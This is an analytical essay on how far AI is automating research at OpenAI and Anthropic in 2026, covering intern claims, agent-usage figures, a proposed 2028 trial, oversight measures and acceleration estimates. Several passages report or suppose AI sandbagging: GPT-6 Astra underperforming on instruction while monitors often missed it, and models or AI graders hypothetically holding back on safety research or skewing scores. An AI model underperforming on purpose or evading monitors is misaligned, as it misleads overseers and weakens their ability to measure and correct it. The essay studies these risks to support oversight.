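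### Whether OpenAI can have an intern and still be below High

For about ten weeks, OpenAI said both that it had an automated research intern and that its best released model was below the High threshold for self-improvement. Both statements concerned the same model, GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki called the research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

The statements are compatible under OpenAI's definitions. An intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while a model rated High has to help every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A system could find most of the bugs that researchers ask it to look for and still be much less useful than an experienced colleague, who would also notice that an experiment was badly designed. The upgrade in November is also consistent with this, because a model just below the High threshold in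 September could have a successor just above it.

OpenAI supported the two statements with different evidence. It used records of how its staff worked with agents to show that it had an intern, and the five tests to show that Astra was below High. But High is defined by a model's impact on OpenAI's researchers, so the staff records are the more direct evidence for that rating too. If they showed that Astra already helped each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, the September rating was too low. If they showed less help, both statements were right. OpenAI could remove the doubt by judging both claims against the same records.

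A company has a motive to use whichever evidence suits its claim, because announcing an AI research intern brings prestige, while rating a model High brings extra safeguards and awkward questions. Outsiders should therefore worry about exaggeration when a company says it has met a research goal, and about understatement when it says a model is below a safety threshold.

Test results could also understate the model's ability if it did badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, OpenAI's monitors often missed it, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The model was following instructions in these experiments, so they are not evidence that it held back on the self-improvement tests, but they do make a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

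Anthropic's March 2025 framework had a separate, lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, which is close to the ordinary meaning of an intern. If OpenAI's intern could do everything a junior researcher does, it would have crossed that threshold, but not the higher one, which is the only one left in the July 2026 version. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

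### A criterion for March 2028

Pachocki's original description of the 2028 goal was "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". An outside assessor could settle whether OpenAI had built one with a trial like this:

1. By 31 March 2028, OpenAI gives the assessor access to a fixed version of the system. Only then does the assessor choose 40 unanswered research questions, eight in each of five areas: training new models, refining trained models, computing efficiency, evaluation and alignment. Three outside researchers must agree that each question would take a skilled person at least three months.
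2. The system receives a two-page brief with the question and the computing power available, but no method. After that nobody corrects, redirects or helps it. People may block an action only for safety reasons.
3. The system submits one report on each question within 90 days. Questions that it abandons count as failures.
4. A report succeeds if the assessor can reproduce the main result and two of three expert reviewers judge it sound and new to the field. The reviewers see it mixed in with human work and don't know which is which. A well-supported negative result counts as a success.
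5. Running the system costs no more than five times what the researchers would have cost. Computing for the experiments is left out, since human researchers would need it too.
6. The system succeeds on at least 20 of the 40 questions, including at least two in each area.

People choose the questions here because Pachocki promised a system that delivers projects, which is a weaker promise than a system that decides what to study. Taken literally, "fully automated AI researcher" would also require the system to find its own questions. The list includes alignment because OpenAI has said the system would advance that field as well as deep learning.

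Asking 40 questions reduces the role of luck. A system that can answer only 35% of such questions would get at least 20 of the 40 right about 4% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of five, it would pass about 25% of the time. A company of OpenAI's size could still afford the larger trial. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, 40 three-month projects represent $10 million of human work, so running the system could cost up to $50 million. OpenAI would have to cooperate, since nobody else can run its unreleased models. If it refused, outsiders could fairly treat the claim as unproven.

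OpenAI could game the trial by using safety checks to steer the system. Suppose the system proposes ten experiments and an OpenAI employee blocks nine of them as unsafe. The employee has then chosen the experiment without giving any advice. The second condition's ban on help isn't enough to prevent this, so the assessor would also need to see every blocked action and compare it with safety rules OpenAI wrote before the trial. A block with no basis in those rules would count as help, and the system would fail that question. If a justified block made a question impossible to finish, the assessor would replace the question with a spare so that OpenAI wasn't penalized for being careful.

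OpenAI could also run the system many times and submit the best result. If a system succeeds on a given question in only 10% of attempts, seven independent attempts give it a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). With staff to pick out the good answers, this weak system would probably pass the overall mark of 20. The trial prevents this by allowing one report per question and no human help in choosing it. The system may make seven attempts of its own, but if it can't tell which one worked and picks at random, its success rate falls back to 10%, or about four questions out of 40. All seven attempts also count towards the cost limit, so the system fails if each costs as much as the human project. If the attempts are cheap and the system can reliably recognise a good one, it should pass, because human researchers also try ideas that fail and report the one that worked.

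## OpenAI's report that it met its first goal

OpenAI judged its research intern itself. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, it wrote that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal it announced the previous autumn. It supported this with figures on how its research staff use coding agents. It didn't say which model was the intern, though Pachocki named GPT-6 Astra elsewhere. It also didn't describe a trial like the one above or report any test that the intern had passed.

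OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted three limits in this definition: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months. The word "can" is just as important, because OpenAI set no success rate. A system that finished one three-day task in ten would arguably qualify.

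In the October livestream, Pachocki had also said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". OpenAI left this out of the September definition, but most of its evidence is about acceleration and does little to show whether agents can finish tasks of a few days.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure that several outlets put in their headlines. An agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

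eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour day (3.1 × 8). One person running four agents at once would get there in 6.2 hours. A person with a single agent could nearly get there by leaving it on day and night, which comes to 24 hours.

Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not what they achieve, so this is not the same as giving everyone three extra researchers. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours and finds nothing wrong adds a full agent-workday, while one that writes a good experiment in twenty minutes adds about 0.04. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that time agents spend retrying failures or exploring dead ends counts too. People also have to set the tasks and check the results, which takes time from their other work.

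The ratio can also understate what the agents achieve. If OpenAI's agents became twice as fast and staff gave them no more work, the ratio would fall to 1.55 even though the agents had achieved just as much.

In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz used the ratio to estimate that output roughly doubles. He compared the agents to two extra factory shifts that run overnight, and counted half their work as scrap because OpenAI had reported that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. The estimate has little to support it, because those tasks had succeeded, and needing human help made the agents' work on them less valuable but not worthless.

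OpenAI later published a survey that comes closer to measuring productivity in its 18 November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they are right, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6 ≈ 1.67). That would be a large gain, but three extra researchers per person would mean roughly four times the output. The 1.7 figure is also based on respondents' opinions about a hypothetical trade.

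In September, OpenAI warned that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures. It didn't claim that its research had become three times faster. But it repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay on what businesses can do with its models, where reporting heavy use of agents also advertises those models.

### What the spending figures show

OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts using the list prices that outside customers pay, so they are not the company's own costs.

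The median was $0 in the first week of January, according to the Korean developer 박정환 (2026) in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*. Tunguz gives $14 for late March, and by mid-August it had reached $601. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the chart on his blog, described a steep rise from late July. Use was very uneven, with the 90th percentile almost twelve times the median. Kahn described a few people running many agents while most used them sparingly.

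Agents have clearly become part of ordinary work at OpenAI, since staff would hardly use them this much if they were useless. But spending can rise without a matching rise in useful work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median spending had reached $2,400 a day by October, four times the August figure. Meanwhile, running time less than doubled, from 3.1 agent-workdays to an average of 5.7 per researcher. This comparison is rough because it uses a median for spending and an average for running time, but it suggests that each hour of running time had become much more expensive. OpenAI listed a shift to more expensive models among the possible reasons for the higher spending.

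### Experiments, code and requests for help

OpenAI also reported that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI noted that this rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. More computing power would let researchers run more experiments even without agents, so an outsider can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

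OpenAI's figures also count everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its measures of agent use cover most of that use, but not all.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases on Epoch AI's list. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and training-run monitoring had also increased notably. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the definition of an intern, who doesn't decide what the team should study, but it gives little support to OpenAI's statement in the same report that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher.

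Some of the most persuasive evidence is that researchers at OpenAI began asking one another for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which those requests had moved. Colleagues said agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The drop in requests suggests that the agents were solving problems, which spending does not. Still, fixing a broken experiment is usually a much smaller job than completing a research task that takes several days.

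### Success on longer tasks

The figures most relevant to the definition are success rates by task length. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks researchers had given agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. But agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, in which a person corrects, redirects or takes over the work.

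Those interventions don't disprove OpenAI's claim, since OpenAI defined an intern as working under human direction. Ordinary interns also ask questions and make mistakes that supervisors have to correct. But OpenAI reported only whether a task had at least one intervention. Correcting a file name would count the same as rewriting most of the code, although in the second case the agent would have done little of the task itself.

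The larger gap is that a four-to-eight-hour task takes a person at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks that long. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This sensibly guards against noisy data, but it is likely to remove the longest tasks first if researchers delegate them less often.

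OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which, according to The Rundown AI, limits how broadly readers can interpret the results. If agents attempt 100 tasks, and 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published success rate would be 67% (40 out of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The exclusion matters especially for research, because it is harder to tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion than whether a program runs. The success data also end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they may largely describe earlier models.

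The November update gave clearer numbers because OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI used a new method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people learning which tasks agents are good at.

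In October, the rate fell by about a quarter when task length doubled (35/46 ≈ 0.76). If it kept falling in the same proportion, agents would complete about 27% of 8-to-16-hour tasks and 20% of 16-to-32-hour tasks (two to four working days) without help. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two data points. The real rates could be much lower, since an agent working for longer has more chances to make a mistake that ruins everything after it.

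If the guess is about right, OpenAI's claim is literally true, because the system "can" do some tasks of a few days on its own, and presumably more with the human direction that the definition allows. But a researcher who left it alone with such a task should expect it to fail about four times out of five.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents "fail 75%" of the tasks in the second group, which is a misreading because the 75% also includes tasks that agents completed with some help.

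The table shows how each published figure bears on the part of the definition that is hardest to meet.

| Figure | What it measures | Bearing on tasks of a few days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Running time | None |
| Over $600 a day at the median, over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Use of models, at list prices | None |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Research activity, with more computing power available | None |
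| Agents' output by phase | The kinds of work people delegate | Slight |
| Requests for technical help | Whether agents replace help from colleagues | Slight, since most such problems are smaller |
| Interventions in successful tasks, September | How often agents need people | Direct, but stated only for 4–8 hours |
| Success without intervention, November | How often agents manage alone | Direct, but reported only for tasks of up to 8 hours |

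### The data an outsider would need

OpenAI could support its claim much better with the records it already collects. It could take every task from one month that it estimated at two days or more and publish how many succeeded, failed or had an uncertain outcome. For each success, it could report how many minutes people spent helping and whether they only answered questions or did part of the work themselves. It would also have to say which model did each task.

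Outsiders would need to be able to check the AI system that judged success. The simplest way is for OpenAI to pick a random sample of tasks, have the researchers who set them grade the results, and publish how often their grades match the AI system's. The estimates of how long tasks would take people need a similar check. METR timed skilled people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI relied on estimates, and a task that the classifier estimates at three days of work might take a person only one.

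None of this would show how much faster research had become. To find that out, Popular AI suggests measuring how much of the agents' activity leads to valid experiments, how many results survive evaluation, and how many become improvements worth adding to a model. A fair comparison would also give some researchers the same computing power without agents. OpenAI has published no such controlled comparison, and a company racing its rivals may be reluctant to take agents away from some of its staff.

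### How people received the announcement

The most common criticism was that OpenAI had judged for itself whether it met the goal. Gear Live pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. OpenAI could therefore choose a definition its system already met and select the figures that looked best, though this doesn't make its claim false.

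In OpenAI's defence, it didn't have to publish anything. 박정환 observed that AI companies often say their research is speeding up, but rarely release charts of what each researcher spends or how often agents succeed. OpenAI explained its methods, called the results preliminary and argued that the law should require companies to track such progress. It also described a two-week pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and included findings that weakened its own case, such as the small share of planning and the number of interventions. Critics could use these findings because OpenAI had disclosed them. A company that feared scrutiny could have announced only that it had met its goal, which would have given outsiders much less to criticise.

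In July, two months before the announcement, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Unlike OpenAI's figures, his remark is a direct comparison with a person, and he knows the work well. But he works for the company that sells the model, and "most tasks" could be mainly short ones.

OpenAI's staff were more critical in interviews for the November update. They complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Contributing ideas goes beyond carrying out well-defined tasks, so this is better evidence of progress towards the 2028 goal than anything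 about running time. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

FutureSearch's 43% estimate is for a separate milestone that requires an "autonomous" system, not for whether OpenAI has a research intern. FutureSearch had lowered the estimate slightly after considering when laboratories would build, and admit to having, systems that run experiments with no human steering. OpenAI had never promised that its intern would be autonomous, and Pachocki used the word "autonomously" only for the system due in 2028. OpenAI could therefore have reached its own goal without meeting FutureSearch's milestone.

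On 5 November, METR published an outside assessment of AI's effect on research progress, but it concerned Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI published an update that gave success rates without human help, which answered some of the objections to its September report. OpenAI said it would keep tracking capability measures for signs of recursive self-improvement, but it gave no date for another update.

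## What companies measure inside, and what the figures leave out

OpenAI chose which records to publish in September and November 2026, and it will choose again as March 2028 approaches. Developers hold much more evidence than they release, including how they divide their computing power, what their agents may do without asking, and how often the agents' work turns out to be wrong. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research institute GovAI, propose 14 measures that would use this evidence. The measures cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how well people can oversee the work.

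### Fourteen measures

Most of the measures help answer more than one of these questions, so the table lists each under the question it helps with most. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' rating of how sensitive the information is, for example because it would help a competitor or embarrass the company.

| Mainly tracks | Measure | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Tests are tidier than real research | Low |
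| Extent | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results depend on how skilled the people are | Low to moderate |
| Extent | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | People misjudge their own speed | Low |
| Extent | How researchers divide their time | Time spent is not output | Low to moderate |
| Extent | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding | Moderate to high |
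| Extent | Share of computing power each activity uses | Customer demand also shifts the shares | High |
| Extent | Computing as a share of research spending | Rises when chips cost more | Moderate |
| Pace | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Mixes better methods with larger scale | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Tests of whether monitoring catches planned sabotage | Leaves open whether AI would try it unprompted | Low to moderate |
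| Oversight | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may notice the test | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it | High |
| Oversight | Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Misses defects that nobody finds | Moderate to high |
| Oversight | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Misses attempts that nobody detects | Moderate to high |
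| Oversight | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

Companies will publish test scores and staff surveys most readily, but neither measures the research directly. The two measures with the highest sensitivity rating, the use of computing power and AI's role in major decisions, are much more direct.

How much AI contributes to decisions may be the most informative measure of progress toward OpenAI's 2028 goal, since high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output in August 2026. A company could collect the data by adding a short form to the approval it already requires before a large training run. The person signing off would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Two years of these forms would show whether AI had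 moved from carrying out plans to making them. However, researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and the forms wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

To measure how it uses computing power, a company would label every job on its machines as training, experiments, serving customers or work by its own agents. If the share used by its own agents grows faster than the share used to serve customers, the company is probably automating more of its research, not just growing. But the agents' share can also fall while they do more research, if they need less computing power to do it.

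Computing as a share of research spending is easier to obtain, because accountants already track both figures, but easier to misread. A company that spends $2 billion on computing and $1 billion on the rest of its research has a computing share of 67%. If computing prices rise by half and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 75% without any change in who does the research.

The most direct measure of the pace of progress is the amount of computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. If this year's model needs half as much as last year's, efficiency has doubled. But some methods reach their full value only at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient when given 30 times as much computing power. A company that bought more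 chips could therefore record a large gain in efficiency without developing a new method.

Time records could show how much research work is automated and how much human oversight it gets. Software would classify what is on researchers' screens and report how much of the day they spend writing code, directing agents and checking the agents' work. Employees may object to the surveillance, and the records would miss work done away from a screen, such as thinking through a problem on a walk.

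Outsiders can estimate a few of these figures, such as headcount from LinkedIn. For the sensitive ones, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. They also want independent bodies to corroborate the figures, because a company that fears regulation might understate how much it has automated. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a collective action problem, in which a company takes on competitive and regulatory risk if it shares such data when others don't. They think common measurements may require an industry agreement or government help.

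### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing agents' work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people actually carry out. They treat oversight capacity, which is how much the company could carry out if it chose to, as a separate quantity.

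Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes a week that need careful review. Staff have time to review 600, but under deadline pressure they review only 400, leaving 600 unreviewed. If they used all their review time, 400 would go unreviewed. If the agents' output then doubled and staff still reviewed 600, 1,400 would go unreviewed.

Automation can narrow the gap, because AI tools can monitor agents continuously, which few employees would accept for themselves. It can also free researchers to do more checking. But people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes in it, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer people to do the checking. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

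Anthropic has tried to narrow its own gap by having Claude review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. When it applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the review is a useful addition. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes in its engineers' code, and Claude might be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

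The defect measure on Chan and colleagues' list would help here. A company would take random samples of AI-made code, analyses and monitoring logs, note what review each had received, and later count the defects and record how long each took to find. If defects became more common while review stayed the same, the agents' work would need more oversight.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic published several internal measurements in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure is probably low, because the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement"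 of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

The company also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with working without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question.

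Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of model use, concluding that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the framing was poor.

METR's own trials show why such answers need checking. In early 2025 it studied experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, according to Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher. Skilled people can therefore be wrong even about whether AI helps them. The tools in the study are now well out of date, so the result isn't evidence about the speed of Anthropic's staff in 2026.

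The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports that a later METR study found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kwa adds that this reluctance had become strong enough to prevent a proper randomised trial. Such a trial would be the best way to measure how useful AI is, but companies will find it harder to run one as AI becomes more useful.

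Anthropic's other figures don't rely on what people believe about their own speed. On the most open-ended coding tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The 76% can't be compared with the 35% that OpenAI reported in October for four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they take. A short puzzle could count as open-ended.

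A fixed test is better for comparing models. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The improvement from 3 to 52 is still informative because both models started with the same program.

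Anthropic also tested research judgment, which matters more for an autonomous researcher. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A judge, also Claude, could see how the session had turned out and decided whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

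Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. In the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If real work contained equal numbers of both kinds, the model would win about 42% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't report the actual mix. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares two models on the same moments.

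### Why more output is not the same as faster progress

Even an accurate count of output is a poor measure of progress if other parts of the work limit overall speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of only about 3.6.

The same law shows why progress could jump with little warning. If AI does 95% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 17 times as fast. If AI then does the last 5% equally fast, research becomes 100 times as fast. The company's records would show the automated share of work rising only from 95% to 100%, while its research became about six times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures describe automation that has already happened, so the measures could show such a jump too late.

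Amdahl's law can't by itself explain why Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. So the extra code must be longer or less useful than the old code, or researchers can use code in place of other work, for example by running ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

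Kwa allows for such substitution with a standard model from economics. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding and now produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

M^β.

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, this gives about 2.8. The result stays between roughly 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, which seems likely, the result falls to about 2.3 to 2.7.

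The quality of the extra code could reduce the gain further. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines on tasks where they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many, though the data came from only ten people. If the same were true at Anthropic, an eightfold increase in code would be about 4.4 times as much after adjusting for the extra lines, and researchers would be about twice as productive. People also build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Kwa's colleagues have had agents redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. In a more valuable example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic counts this among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save the company four years of research time.

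Kwa's best guess is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, which would make his figure too low.

Computing power is a second limit. A researcher who writes experiments three times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is

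L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is the increase in researchers' productivity and C the increase in computing power. With no extra computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. They would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double it.

This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress when many staff felt several times more productive. It also gives another reason to doubt the poll. If researchers produced four times as much, the formula implies that progress was already more than twice as fast, which contradicts Anthropic's statement.

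Kwa notes that computing power is also tripling each year. Under this formula, that growth alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6. A company that reports faster progress in 2028 should therefore also report how much its computing power grew over the same period.

### An estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They inferred the figure from METR's outside assessment of the company.

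Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index METR used, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because speedups multiply, that guess implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

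The result depends on those two inputs, and both are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate of the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. The 80% figure is a guess. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.4.

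Still, Kwa's calculation from July supports a similar figure. Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would make progress about 1.65 times as fast. Kwa started from lines of code and METR from benchmark scores, so their agreement is some reason to take the estimate seriously, although both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

Press reports made the finding sound broader. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, which leave out much of the judgment an autonomous researcher would need.

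Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from public information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as one sudden improvement, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The acceleration became much clearer once METR included internal models. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

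Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed in emphasis. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2 or how uncertain Anthropic was.

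The difference matters because doubling the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

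The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Such a system would be at least as capable as the one OpenAI promised for March 2028, and would arrive before that date.

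### When the model does part of the measuring

Many of these figures assume that AI systems perform as well as they can on the work people give them. But a model could underperform on purpose, and its developer might not notice. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, the company's monitors often missed it.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this weakness. A company would tell a model to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results in a copy of the company's research systems, then report what share of the attempts its monitors caught. A low share would mean the company's other figures deserve less trust, though it wouldn't show that a model had ever held back without being told to.

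Hidden underperformance could distort one of the comparisons that Chan and colleagues most want companies to make, between the automation of safety research and that of capabilities research. Suppose a model could complete 30% of the tasks in either field, but held back on safety research and completed only 20% there. A researcher unaware of this would conclude that the model was 1.5 times as good at capabilities research as at safety research. The company might then assign more people to safety because the model seemed worse at it. If the previous model had always done its best, the measured automation of safety research could also fall from one model to the next even as ability rose.

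AI systems also do some of the grading. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether its coding sessions had succeeded and to evaluate the next steps that Claude proposed. OpenAI used an AI system to decide which of its agents' tasks had succeeded. An AI grader that performed below its ability could mark some work too harshly or too generously, and those errors would affect the figures that outsiders use to check the company's claims.

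Companies could test for this by slipping work with known faults into what the judge reviews. They could also give the judge the same piece of work twice, described once as safety research and once as capabilities research, and compare the scores.

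## How well AI does original research when tested

Companies' internal records cover only the work their staff delegated to AI, but in an experiment, researchers can set the task, limit how much help the AI gets and compare its result with a person's. In the 2026 experiments, agents beat experienced researchers on problems where a computer could score every attempt, but did poorly when they had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising and whether they had answered the question.

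### Problems with a score

The most impressive result comes from the Anthropic agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets many of them wrong. The aim is to train the student on these labels so that it ends up better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

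PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

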